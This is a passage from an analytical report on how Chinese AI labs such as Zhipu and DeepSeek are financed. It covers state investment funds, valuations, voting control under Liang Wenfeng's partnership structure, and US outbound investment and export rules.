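| Total | | | 3.54 billion | About 16% |

The Chengdu figure comes from Reuters. Zhuhai Huafa lent its money through convertible notes, loans that turn into shares, and received the shares in May 2025.

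The list is incomplete. Two Hangzhou city companies also invested in March 2025, and Beijing's AI fund invested in April, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). Zhipu raised CNY2.455 billion in its final pre-listing rounds, completed in May 2025. All but CNY825 million of that came from the three 2025 investors in the table and three others whose payments are known, so Hangzhou and Beijing together invested at most CNY825 million. Public investors therefore supplied between 42% and about 52% of everything Zhipu raised before listing, or slightly more if a few funds with mixed ownership count as public.

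Press reports gave higher figures. The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek's success* (2025) put Zhipu's total funding above CNY10 billion in April 2025, well over what it had raised by the time it listed. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* reported CNY3 billion from city-linked investors in the first seven months of 2025. The total is that high only if it includes private investors such as Lenovo's venture arm and the full CNY1 billion that Shanghai had announced. Zhipu issued shares for only CNY500 million of Shanghai's money before the listing. Shanghai may have used the other half differently, such as to buy existing shares, or may not have invested it.

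The public investors also bought in late, at high prices. Zhipu sold shares at CNY66.50 in an early round, CNY142 in February 2023, CNY288 in August 2024 and CNY605 in December 2024 (all before a later ten-for-one split). Meituan got 4.27% of the company for CNY300 million in 2023, while Tianjin's fund paid more than three times as much at the end of 2024 for a smaller stake. This is why public investors could supply over two fifths of the money but own only about 16% of the shares.

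They have done well anyway. At the share price of 20 November 2026, Tianjin's stake was worth about HK$5.1 billion, more than four times what the fund had paid. But Chinese company law bars holders of pre-listing shares from selling for a year after the listing, so the fund cannot sell until January 2027, when the price may be very different.

More state money came in with the listing. Eleven cornerstone investors, which are institutions that commit in advance to buy and hold a fixed amount, took HK$2.98 billion of shares. CGTN (2026) listed Beijing state capital among them, along with insurers and public funds, but did not break down the total. Together they bought just under 6% of the company, counting the newly issued shares, so the state-owned portion was smaller than that.

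### Could the public investors outvote the founders?

State investors probably could not control Zhipu by themselves. Before the listing, Tang Jie, chairman Liu Debing and the other founders, along with the entities through which they and the staff hold shares, held 33.03% of the company and had agreed to vote together. The known state investors held less than half as much, and even if all of the remaining CNY825 million was state money, their combined stake would have been about 19%. They also represent many governments, several of which compete for the same companies, so it would probably take an instruction from the central government to make them vote as a bloc.

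The founders' position is weaker than Yan Junjie's at MiniMax, though. The new shares issued at the listing cut their stake to about 30%, less than the one-third of votes needed to block major changes. If the public investors acted together and won over some venture funds and platform companies, they could outvote the founders. There is no public sign that anyone has tried.

A lab without state shareholders is still subject to state influence. Even before DeepSeek took outside money, it answered to the same regulator as Zhipu, recruited from the same state universities and depended on the same national chip policy.

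### What the cities received

The way Zhipu set up its subsidiaries may reflect the conditions attached to local funding. In September 2024 it set up a Beijing subsidiary with registered capital of CNY300 million, exactly the amount the Daxing district fund invested that December. In October it set up a Tianjin subsidiary with registered capital of CNY950 million, exactly the amount the Tianjin fund invested two months later.

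Zhipu probably agreed to put the money where it came from, since two such matches are less likely than one to be a coincidence. Registered capital is only an amount the owner commits to pay in, and it can usually do so over several years, so the figure does not show how much work Zhipu does in Tianjin. The subsidiaries could be full research offices or little more than an address.

The link was explicit in Shanghai, where the city's investment came with a partnership to build AI infrastructure there, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*. These cases suggest that local governments influence where a lab opens offices and buys equipment. That can take up the lab's money and management time, but it is much less influence than deciding what models the lab trains.

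### Subsidies and public contracts

The state can also help a lab without buying shares, most simply through grants. Zhipu's grants seem to have been small. Chinese companies usually report government grants under "other income", and Zhipu's total other income in 2024 was CNY19.3 million, less than 1% of its research and development spending. In the first half of 2025 it was CNY4.6 million. The true amount of grants could be higher, because accounting rules also let companies subtract grants from their costs rather than report them as income.

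Cheaper computing would not show up in that figure either. Under a computing voucher scheme, a city pays part of a company's bill for renting processors. Shanghai announced CNY600 million in these vouchers in 2025, along with CNY300 million for using AI models and CNY100 million for training data. If a voucher covers 30% of a CNY10 million bill, the lab pays CNY7 million and the data centre still receives the full CNY10 million. If the centre raises its prices because customers have vouchers, some of the subsidy goes to the centre's owner. Several inland provinces have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which helps the labs indirectly and gives the data centres a reason to stop buying Nvidia chips.

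Shanghai's CNY600 million in vouchers is small compared with the labs' needs, and many companies share it. Zhipu alone spent over five times as much on research and development in 2025. The vouchers help a small start-up more than any of the four independent labs.

Public contracts could matter more because they bring in revenue and show other customers that the product works. Zhipu sells to public-sector bodies, and one of its projects monitors bus traffic for a city's transport managers. The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* reported that local government funds had helped Zhipu win contracts with state-owned companies, but it did not name a contract or give an amount.

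Zhipu's filing summary does not separate public-sector revenue from the rest, but the public-sector share is probably below 75%, and perhaps far below. In the first half of 2025, installations on customers' own machines brought in 85% of revenue, and those in mainland China brought in 75%. Government bodies and state-owned companies often want this kind of installation because their data stays on their own computers, but so do private banks and manufacturers. The five largest customers' share of revenue fell from 61.5% in 2023 to 40% in the first half of 2025, and the largest customer accounted for 11%, so losing one public contract would have hurt Zhipu but not put it out of business.

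Beraja and colleagues found in earlier research that Chinese government purchases of facial recognition stimulated innovation. In later work, they put government procurement of AI at US$5.6 billion a year. Most of that cannot have gone to language models, since the entire Chinese market for them was worth only CNY5.3 billion (about US$0.7 billion) in 2024. If public bodies start buying language models on the scale that they bought surveillance systems, they could influence the labs more as customers than as shareholders.

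### Do state funds pick good companies?

Beraja and colleagues did the most detailed study of this question. They combined two commercial investment databases with China's company registry to trace money from 1,863 government venture funds to the companies that finally received it. They had to trace it through up to four layers of other funds, because 82% of the government funds' investments went into other funds. To find AI companies, they searched the registry's business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics". Of the 1.4 million companies they found, 9,623 had received a total of about US$184 billion in government venture money by 2023.

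The researchers measured a company's quality by the number of AI software products it had made. At the time of investment, companies backed by private funds had on average produced three times as much software as those backed by government funds. The government-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed ones still had more software in total.

The fast growth is partly due to a low starting point. A company that goes from two products to twelve has grown by 500%, while one that goes from six to thirty has grown by only 400% but has far more products. Still, government-backed companies also did better than similar companies without venture money, which is evidence against the idea that officials simply waste public money or give it to friends. Both government and private funds did especially well when they invested in companies from their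 home region, perhaps because they knew more about them.

The study also looked at 4,115 AI companies that had both government and private investors. Government money came first in about 71% of the cases where the researchers could determine the order. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly rather than through another fund, and the difference was larger for companies that had produced little software. The researchers infer that private investors treat a direct government investment as useful information, either about the company or about which businesses the government will favour.

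This evidence is descriptive. Government funds did not choose companies at random, so the study cannot show what would have happened to the same companies without the funding. A count of software products is also a poor measure of a frontier lab's output, because the lab may put most of its effort into one large model. The data ends in 2023, before public investors put any significant money into Zhipu.

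Luong and colleagues reached a less favourable view from audits, interviews and press reports. They found that many guidance funds were badly managed, left money unspent, duplicated one another and avoided the early-stage companies they were supposed to help. This is compatible with government money arriving first in 71% of cases, because a fund can invest before any private fund does and still choose an established company. The two studies also use different evidence. Audits and news stories tend to concentrate on failures, while investment databases may over-represent successful deals.

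Using a dataset of Chinese venture firms, funds and deals, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, found that government venture investment had grown rapidly since 2014 and gradually came to grow faster than private venture capital. Government and private funds invested in broadly similar industries, though government funds put more into manufacturing. The study attributes the growth in government investment to a reform of China's budget law. If the reform caused much of that growth, more state shareholders do not necessarily mean that officials want more control over companies. Cheng and colleagues present equity as a possible substitute for subsidies, which are simple to hand out but poorly targeted.

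### Director or follower?

These findings fit two accounts of the state's role. The state may decide which labs become large, with private investors following its lead, or it may buy into companies after private investors have shown that those companies are promising.

The order in which Zhipu's investors bought in mostly supports the second account. Venture funds and Meituan invested before any of the public funds in the table, and the price had risen about ninefold from an early round by the time most of the public money was invested. CAS Star, a venture firm with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, complicates this because it owned 10.67% when Zhipu was founded in 2019, but it looks more like a specialist investor in university spin-offs than an arm of industrial policy.

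The size of the late investments gives the director account more support. Known public investors supplied at least 70% of the CNY4.4 billion that Zhipu raised in its last pre-listing series, from December 2024 to May 2025. Zhipu had revenue of CNY312 million in 2024 and spent seven times that on research and development. Without the public money, it would probably have had to slow down, list earlier or sell its shares at a lower price. Although the state did not discover Zhipu, its funding may well have determined how large the company could become before going public.

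Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two accounts:

- The investment contracts would show whether public investors had vetoes or conditions that private investors in the same round did not.
- A lab that private investors had given up on would be a good test. A director would keep funding it if it served national policy, while a follower would leave too.
- Researchers could compare a lab before and after its first large state investment with a similar lab that took none. Moonshot after May 2026 is a possible case, though China Mobile's stake may be too small to have an effect.
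- The most telling case would be a decision that cost the other shareholders money and benefited the government, especially if labs without state investors had chosen differently.

Beraja and colleagues cite a field experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu as raising the possibility that government investors interfere politically in companies' decisions. No such interference is publicly known at Zhipu. On present evidence, the state followed private investors in choosing Zhipu, supplied much of the money for its growth, and probably influenced where it set up subsidiaries. The public funds will be free to sell their shares in January 2027, and their decisions will offer a small test of the view that the state followed private investors. A city would have good reason to sell at a profit if it mainly wanted a return, but would keep its shares if it wanted a lasting hold on the company.

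## DeepSeek: from hedge fund profits to outside investors

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang Wenfeng co-founded, had paid for everything from its own balance sheet. Five months later, DeepSeek had raised about CNY156.5 billion in two rounds from backers including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China's two largest phone companies, but Liang kept control of nearly all the votes.

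### How a hedge fund paid for a lab

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which means computer models choose its trades. Clients supply the money and typically pay a small percentage of the assets each year as a management fee and a share of any profit as a performance fee.

Suppose a fund manages CNY10 billion and charges 1% a year plus 20% of the profit. If it returns 30%, it earns CNY100 million in management fees and CNY600 million in performance fees. In a year with no profit, it earns only the CNY100 million. The fund's owners keep what remains after paying for salaries and computers, and they can spend it on an AI lab without asking the clients.

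High-Flyer does not publish accounts. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that its funds had returned about 57% on average in 2025, and cited an estimate that this brought in more than US$700 million of revenue, or roughly CNY5 billion. That would have more than covered Zhipu's research spending for the year. But 2025 was an exceptional year, and fee income can drop quickly. At the end of 2021, High-Flyer apologised to its clients for poor results.

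High-Flyer's computers may have mattered more to DeepSeek than its cash. High-Flyer had built two clusters for its trading research before DeepSeek existed. The first cost about CNY200 million and had some 1,100 graphics chips. The second cost about CNY1 billion and had around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which the US government barred from sale to China in October 2022. DeepSeek started in 2023 with equipment that a new Chinese lab could no longer buy legally. None of this support appeared in any funding round.

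DeepSeek's costs are only partly known. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model put the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about US$5.6 million at an assumed rent of US$2 per chip-hour. Many people took this for the cost of building the model, but it excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the purchase of the machines. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the servers available to High-Flyer and DeepSeek had cost about US$1.6 billion. That estimate relies on an outsider's guess about how many chips they owned, but it is probably a better indication than the US$5.6 million of what a new competitor would have had to spend.

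Liang gave the Chinese outlet 36Kr two reasons for doing without outside investors. In 2023 he said that venture funds eventually need to sell their stakes and want a product early, which fits badly with a lab that puts research first. A year later he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He still described the company in much the same way after deciding to raise money. In May 2026 he told prospective investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent, a person who knew about the meeting told Jiang.

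### Why the fund's profits stopped being enough

Li's *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that rising computing costs forced DeepSeek to reconsider its resistance to outside capital. In September, 智通财经's *新股消息* (2026) reported that DeepSeek wanted the second round's money for computing infrastructure, model development, and hiring and keeping staff. ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi had hired away some of its researchers.

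DeepSeek was also growing quickly. In late June it announced it was trying to at least double the size of every department, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek公司今年4月增资*. In September it had about 300 employees and said it would hire another 150.

An outside round also puts a price on employees' shares. ByteDance can tell a researcher what its shares are worth because it regularly buys them back from staff. Before June, DeepSeek could offer shares only at a value it had set itself. In June, outside investors paid a price that valued 0.01% of the company at about CNY35 million. A researcher offered that stake could not necessarily sell it for that amount, but could use the valuation to compare DeepSeek's offer with a rival's.

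Staff costs better explain why DeepSeek needed a price for its shares than why it needed so much cash. Even at a generous CNY5 million each, 450 employees would cost CNY2.25 billion a year, which High-Flyer might have covered in a good year. The two rounds raised about 30 times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025, and only computing could plausibly use that much.

### The June round

金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) reported the payments in the second and third columns of this table, citing people who knew about the deal. The stakes in the last column come from registry records.

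| Investor | Paid (CNY billion) | Share of the round | Stake in DeepSeek after the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 39% | Already the majority owner |
| Tencent | 10 | 20% | 2.8% |
| CATL and an affiliated fund | 5 | 10% | 1.4% |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | About 3 each | 6% each | 0.8% to 0.9% each |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 each | 3% each | 0.4% each |
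| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 | 2% | 0.28% |
| Total | About 51 | 100% | |

NetEase makes games and JD.com is an online retailer. Monolith and the two smaller firms are Chinese investment managers.

The payment amounts came from unnamed sources, but the registry supports them. All the outside investors except the national fund invested through one partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which received 8.52% of DeepSeek. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that Tencent holds just over 33% of the partnership, CATL and its affiliate about 17%, and NetEase and JD.com about 10% each. If the partnership raised CNY30 billion, those shares correspond to about CNY10 billion for Tencent, CNY5 billion for CATL and its affiliate, and CNY3 billion each for NetEase and JD.com, which matches the amounts the sources gave.

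Liang's CNY20 billion is harder to trace. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal amount that determines each owner's percentage, rose from CNY15 million to about CNY16.45 million in July, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The partnership's 8.52% and the national fund's 0.28% account for the whole increase, which is 8.8% of the new total, so Liang received no new shares in that step. At the outsiders' price, his money would have bought about 5.7% of the company.

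Liang may have put the money in earlier. DoNews' *DeepSeek公司近期增资至1500万* (2026) reported that DeepSeek raised its registered capital from CNY10 million to CNY15 million in April. If Liang's CNY20 billion paid for that whole increase, it valued DeepSeek at CNY60 billion, about a sixth of the June price. The low price would have mattered little to Liang, because he already owned most of the company and the new shares would mostly have diluted his own stake. He could also have paid the money in without taking any new shares. The registry does not show which of these happened, or whether he has paid the full amount.

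### CNY351 billion or CNY400 billion?

The best evidence of DeepSeek's June valuation comes from Anhui Korrun, a Shenzhen-listed luggage company. Korrun told its shareholders in July that it had put money into a Monolith fund that invested CNY2.9 billion for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) described the filing as rare public evidence of the round's price.

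CNY2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = CNY350.88 billion

Korrun paid CNY40 million for 1.4% of the fund, which gives it an indirect stake of about 0.0114% in DeepSeek, according to 京报网's *DeepSeek估值超3500亿元* (2026).

Other published figures ran from CNY320 billion to about CNY400 billion:

| Basis | Valuation after the June round (CNY billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Korrun's filing | 350.88 |
| 证券时报, from the filings of Korrun and the vitamin company By-Health | 320 to 350 |
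| People who knew about the deal, cited by Jiang and 金融界 | About 400 |

By-Health rounded its stake to 0.04%, so its filing gives only a rough valuation of DeepSeek. Of the two candidate valuations, CNY351 billion and CNY400 billion, the lower one fits the registry data better. Outside investors paid CNY30.98 billion for 8.8% of the company, which implies a valuation of CNY352 billion. At CNY400 billion, the same stake would have cost them over CNY35 billion.

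CNY351 billion is also exactly the sum of the CNY51 billion round and a valuation of CNY300 billion before the round, and negotiators tend to agree on round numbers. The higher figure might have come from someone adding the new money to a valuation of about CNY350 billion that already included it.

### The October round

DeepSeek began its second round in mid-July, weeks after closing the first, and reportedly finished it in October. It registered the new capital on 17 November, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*. The 31 investors bought in through another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Several belong to the same group, because CATL invested through three funds.

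Tencent and CATL each supplied 9.5653% of the partnership's money, the largest shares. Their stakes in DeepSeek are much smaller because the partnership owns only part of the company:

9.5653% × 17.265% = 1.65%, or about 1.7%

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) gave the percentage for almost every investor. The table groups the investors by type and converts the percentages into money, based on Tencent's reported payment of CNY10 billion.

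| Investors | Share of the partnership | Approximate payment (CNY billion) | Indirect stake in DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet companies: Tencent, Meituan, NetEase, Ctrip, Xiaohongshu | 17.2% | 18 | 3.0% |
| Manufacturers: CATL, vivo, Midea, Luxshare, Geely | 19.0% | 20 | 3.3% |
| Chip companies and funds: GigaDevice, Shixi Capital and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 6.4% | 7 | 1.1% |
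| State-owned and state-linked investors: China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities, and funds linked to the insurer China Life and the investment bank CICC | 24.9% | 26 | 4.3% |
| Venture and other investment firms: Monolith, CPE, IDG Capital, Boyu and six others | 32.5% | 34 | 5.6% |

China Mobile and the Citic Securities entity each supplied about 7.7%, or CNY8 billion. JD.com, which had invested in June, is not on the list.

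DeepSeek has not confirmed how much it raised, but the investors' percentages make the reported total of about CNY105.5 billion, which came from unnamed people, more credible. If the partnership raised about CNY104.5 billion, nearly all the percentages convert to round sums: CNY10 billion for Tencent, 8 billion for China Mobile, 5 billion for the China Life fund and 500 million for one of the CICC investors. With a very different total, most of them would convert to odd amounts.

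The registered contributions can understate what investors paid. 钛媒体 listed Tencent's as CNY329 million, a nominal figure that sets its share of the partnership. Tencent reportedly paid about 30 times that amount.

The valuation of CNY615.5 billion published by Yicai Global and other outlets is probably about CNY10 billion too high, a minor difference of under 2%. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) reported that the round raised registered capital from CNY16.447 million to CNY19.919 million, so the new investors bought 17.43% of the enlarged company. Dividing the CNY105.5 billion they invested by 17.43% gives a valuation of CNY605 billion. 智通财经 had reported in September that the company was valued at CNY500 billion before the new money, and adding the CNY105.5 billion gives about the same result.

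The partnership's 17.265% stake is about 0.16 percentage points short of the 17.43%. Someone outside the partnership received the difference, which would have cost about CNY0.98 billion at the round's price. The partnership was the only new shareholder, so the buyer must have been an existing one. It was probably the national AI fund, which holds its shares directly and had already invested CNY0.98 billion in June, although the matching amounts are the only evidence for this.

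The reported starting value of CNY500 billion in October was 42% above the valuation at the end of the June round, so Tencent's first CNY10 billion was worth about CNY14 billion on paper before DeepSeek had announced any commercial results for the period. Tencent has now paid CNY20 billion for about 4% of the company, and CATL has paid CNY15 billion for about 2.8%.

### How Liang keeps the votes

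The investors in both partnerships are limited partners, so they do not run them. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reported that the managing partner of both is Hangzhou Chengce, a small company 99% owned by Liang. Liang therefore decides how to vote the investors' shares.

Chengce needs almost none of its own money to do this. Its share of the October partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors came in (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). The investors who supplied the other 99.9999% have no votes in DeepSeek.

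IT之家 reported that Liang also owns about 67.4% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. After the October round diluted the June investors, the two partnerships together hold about 24.3%. Liang can therefore vote roughly 92% of the shares. Most of the rest probably belongs to staff and early colleagues, and the national fund has about 0.4% if it did invest twice.

Liang's own stake is just above the two thirds needed for major decisions. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company and Liang bought none, his own stake would fall below that threshold, to about 61%, but with the partnerships he would still have about 83% of the votes. The partnerships add little to his control today, but they would let him raise a good deal more money without losing it.

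This arrangement gives investors less power than MiniMax's ten-vote shares do. Alibaba has a few votes at MiniMax and an executive on the board. DeepSeek's limited partners cannot vote even on a change to the company's articles unless their contracts provide for it.

The June investors also reportedly accepted a five-year lock-up, which bars them from selling their stakes until mid-2031 if it runs from the closing of the round. Non-voting investors like these can usually at least sell.

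The October contracts are not public, and DeepSeek has not disclosed whether the new investors accepted the same lock-up, receive regular financial reports, or have redemption or veto rights. It has also not disclosed whether any investor provided part of its investment as computing power, as Alibaba did at Moonshot. Any of these terms could give an investor some influence. Redemption rights would matter most, because they could oblige DeepSeek to return billions of yuan if it did not go public by an agreed date.

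### Investors who could not bargain

DeepSeek could impose such terms because far more people wanted to invest than it had room for. 杨 reported that it screened the institutions behind each fund and rejected one investor that several fund managers had competed to sign up. Investors received few documents about the company. Some asked their fund managers to negotiate better conditions and were told there was no room for discussion. A person close to the deal said that DeepSeek gave June's investors priority in the second round, which gave them a reason not to cause trouble between the rounds.

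Some industrial companies could not join the partnership directly and had to invest through an investment firm's fund. Monolith's fund, which supplied CNY7.5 billion for the October round, is backed by 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the bubble tea chain Mixue and a gold miner. Mixue holds its stake in DeepSeek through both the fund and the partnership, so it is hard to see how it could influence the lab. Several would-be investors stayed out because they calculated that taxes and other costs at each layer would reduce their return too much.

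Liang was apparently willing to make an exception to his partnership structure for the national AI fund, but not for every state investor that asked. In June the fund bought its shares directly, outside the partnership, so it can vote them. As a shareholder in a limited company, it also has a legal right to inspect financial reports and ask to see the accounts. No other outside investor is known to have the same arrangement. In the October round, one state investor refused on principle to join the partnership and did not invest.

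### How much of DeepSeek belongs to the state

State-owned capital supplied 27% of the October round, according to press reports that 刘 cited. The table of investors supports this figure, since the state-owned and state-linked group supplied about 25% of the partnership's money, and adding the SMIC-linked fund and the national fund's apparent second payment brings the total to 27%.

The state-linked group in the table and the national fund together own only about 4.7% of DeepSeek, whereas public investors held about 16% of Zhipu before its listing. The total public stake in DeepSeek is somewhat higher, because public money also reaches the company through other funds. 证券时报 found that five large Chinese banks, four of them state-controlled, own small indirect stakes through a national environmental fund.

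The rise from 2% of the first round to 27% of the second could mean that the government wanted a larger presence in the company. It could also reflect which investors in China can put in CNY8 billion. China Mobile and China Telecom also have their own commercial reasons to invest, and they hold their shares through Liang's partnership on the same terms as Tencent. Most of the government's money went through a structure that gives it no vote, which would be an odd choice if it had wanted control.

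### Do the investors have any hold on DeepSeek?

China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026) noted that the limited rights of most investors had not deterred interest in DeepSeek. The investors have almost no formal power over the lab. Chinese partnership law allows limited partners to inspect the partnership's accounts and to sue if the manager harms their interests, but neither right would let Tencent stop a model release or change a research budget.

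Votes are only one of the six ways to influence a lab, however, and Liang's structure does nothing about several of the others.

DeepSeek's need for another round gives investors little leverage at the moment. The company does not publish its spending, but if it spent CNY30 billion a year, over nine times what Zhipu spent on research in 2025, the CNY156.5 billion would last about five years. If it tried to match Alibaba's planned spending on AI and cloud computing, the money would run out in about 15 months. Sales would not help much in that case, since China Money Network put DeepSeek's revenue at US$400 million to US$500 million a year, or around CNY3 billion. That revenue figure needs caution, because the same article named Alibaba as an investor and the registry lists do not.

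Chips are a more serious constraint, because money alone does not secure them. China Mobile and China Telecom own data centres, and three of the October investors come from the chip industry. DeepSeek has also invested about CNY175 million in the listing of the memory chip maker ChangXin. DeepSeek would listen to an investor that could get it scarce equipment sooner, even if that investor had no vote. But DeepSeek runs its models on Huawei's hardware, and Huawei is not on either list of investors. As DeepSeek's most important supplier, Huawei may therefore have more influence than any shareholder except Liang.

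Customers could also put pressure on DeepSeek. It looked for investors whose businesses could be useful to it, and some of the internet companies in the second round plan to work with it, according to a person whom 杨 interviewed. Tencent could offer DeepSeek's models to a huge number of users, and carmakers and phone makers could build them into their products. If a few such partners provided most of DeepSeek's revenue, they could ask for features, support or early access. But DeepSeek publishes its model weights, which lets many companies use its models without becoming customers.

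The planned listing is the clearest sign so far that outside money may be changing the company. Liang used to say that DeepSeek was in no hurry to list and that listing was not its aim. In September it hired a chief financial officer from the venture capital firm Hillhouse, and it has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. Citic Securities also indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek, so it would gain from a high share price as well as from its fees.

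Still, this does not show that investors forced Liang to list. Those in the partnerships have no votes they could use to demand a listing. Liu (刘) mentioned the listing preparations alongside the more complex investor relations and commercial expectations DeepSeek has faced since the funding, but did not report that any investor had asked for a listing. A listing would also help Liang by letting employees sell their shares and giving the lab another source of money for computing. Better evidence of investor influence would be DeepSeek dropping a research project, or keeping a model's weights private, after an investor objected, but no such case is publicly known.

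On present evidence, Tencent, CATL and the state-owned companies have bought a financial interest in DeepSeek and good access to its founder, but not the power to overrule him. The arrangement also leaves DeepSeek unusually dependent on Liang. If he changed his mind about research, open weights or safety, no outside shareholder could outvote him, and the June investors could not sell their shares in protest.

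## Limits on foreign capital from Washington and Beijing

All the named investors in DeepSeek's October round were Chinese. Fifteen years ago, a promising Chinese startup would probably have raised US dollars from venture funds, whose backers often included American university endowments. The US and Chinese governments now both restrict that kind of investment. US officials do not want American money and expertise to help build AI that China's army or intelligence services could use. Chinese officials worry about foreigners obtaining strategic technology and data.

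### How dollars reached a Chinese startup

A dollar fund normally bought shares in a holding company outside mainland China, often in the Cayman Islands, rather than in the Chinese business itself. The holding company passed the money to a Chinese subsidiary. Bankers call this a "red-chip" structure. The subsidiary could own the business where Chinese law allowed foreign ownership. Where the law capped it, as in many internet services, the founders kept the business in their own names and signed contracts giving the subsidiary control and a claim on the profits. A business controlled through such contracts is called a variable interest entity, or VIE.

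Once the holding company listed in New York or Hong Kong, the fund got its money back by selling its shares there, beyond the reach of China's exchange controls. The Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures* reports that the structure also gave foreign funds familiar legal rights, and that Chinese regulators tacitly accepted it for years. The contracts were the structure's weak point because, if a founder broke them, investors might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get around Chinese ownership limits.

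Moonshot and MiniMax raised money through Cayman companies, while Zhipu and DeepSeek are mainland companies. HSG, once the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia, backed Moonshot. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the oil company Saudi Aramco, reportedly joined a Zhipu funding round in 2024.

However, some offshore money comes from Chinese companies. Moonshot had raised more than US$2.2 billion offshore by April 2026, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). The investors included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the social media company Xiaohongshu, as well as HSG. Counting the whole sum as foreign capital would overstate how much Moonshot depended on foreign investors.

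### What the US investment rule forbids

The main US restriction is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (2024), which took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. They must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making banned investments. The Treasury reasons that American investors bring management help, contacts and prestige as well as cash.

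For AI developers in China, the rule depends mostly on how much computing went into training their models:

- Above 10²³ operations, a US investor may buy a stake but must notify the Treasury.
- Above 10²⁵ operations, the investment is illegal.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the ban starts at 10²⁴.
- If the developer intends the system for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, the ban applies whatever the amount of computing.

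A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Zhipu's GLM-130B, from 2022, had 130 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens:

6 × (130 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³

Zhipu had passed the notification threshold more than two years before the rule took effect. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. Judging by V3 alone, an American fund could legally have bought DeepSeek shares in early 2025 if DeepSeek had offered them and the fund had notified the Treasury.

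Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably over the 10²⁵ limit. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would cross the limit if it used 56 billion parameters per token, or 2% of its total. Its predecessor K2 used about 3%. An investor cannot safely rely on such guesses, because the Treasury may treat anyone who fails to make a reasonable inquiry as having known that the model was over the limit. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury can force the investor to sell.

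The exceptions are broad, however. US investors may buy publicly traded shares on any exchange if they get no more than standard minority rights. They may put up to US$2 million into a foreign venture fund that backs Chinese AI, or more if the fund promises not to use their money for such deals. Binding commitments made before 2025 also remain valid, so an endowment that pledged money to a Chinese fund in 2023 could still be financing new investments today.

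Under the COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, ending the programme would effectively require congressional approval, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026). The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the restricted sectors and lets the government publish a database of the companies the rule covers, but it keeps the exception for listed shares. The 2025 rule applies until the act's changes take effect, which requires new Treasury regulations due by about March 2027.

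Five days after the signing, the Treasury made it easier for Americans to take part in Chinese listings. It said a US investor could agree to buy shares before a company listed, provided the shares were trading by the time the investor received them. US banks could also help with the listing if they did not acquire untraded shares. MiniMax began trading 17 days later, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among its underwriters.

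### What the Entity List adds

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, an export blacklist, in January 2025. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology, even from a third country or from another company within China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department added seven Southeast Asian firms in November 2026 over the risk that they would divert advanced chips, required a licence to send them any item under its control, and said it would deny applications by default.

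The Treasury's rule bans private American investment in a company on the Entity List if any of its AI work falls under the rule, including models that would otherwise require only notification. So an American venture fund could not have joined Zhipu's 2025 rounds, even if all of Zhipu's models had been trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Entity List does not itself stop anyone from buying shares, and the same fund can buy Zhipu's on the Hong Kong exchange today.

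The table compares the US measures. Where it shows that an investor may buy listed shares, this assumes a passive stake.

| US measure | What it mainly restricts | Private share purchases by Americans | Purchases of listed shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
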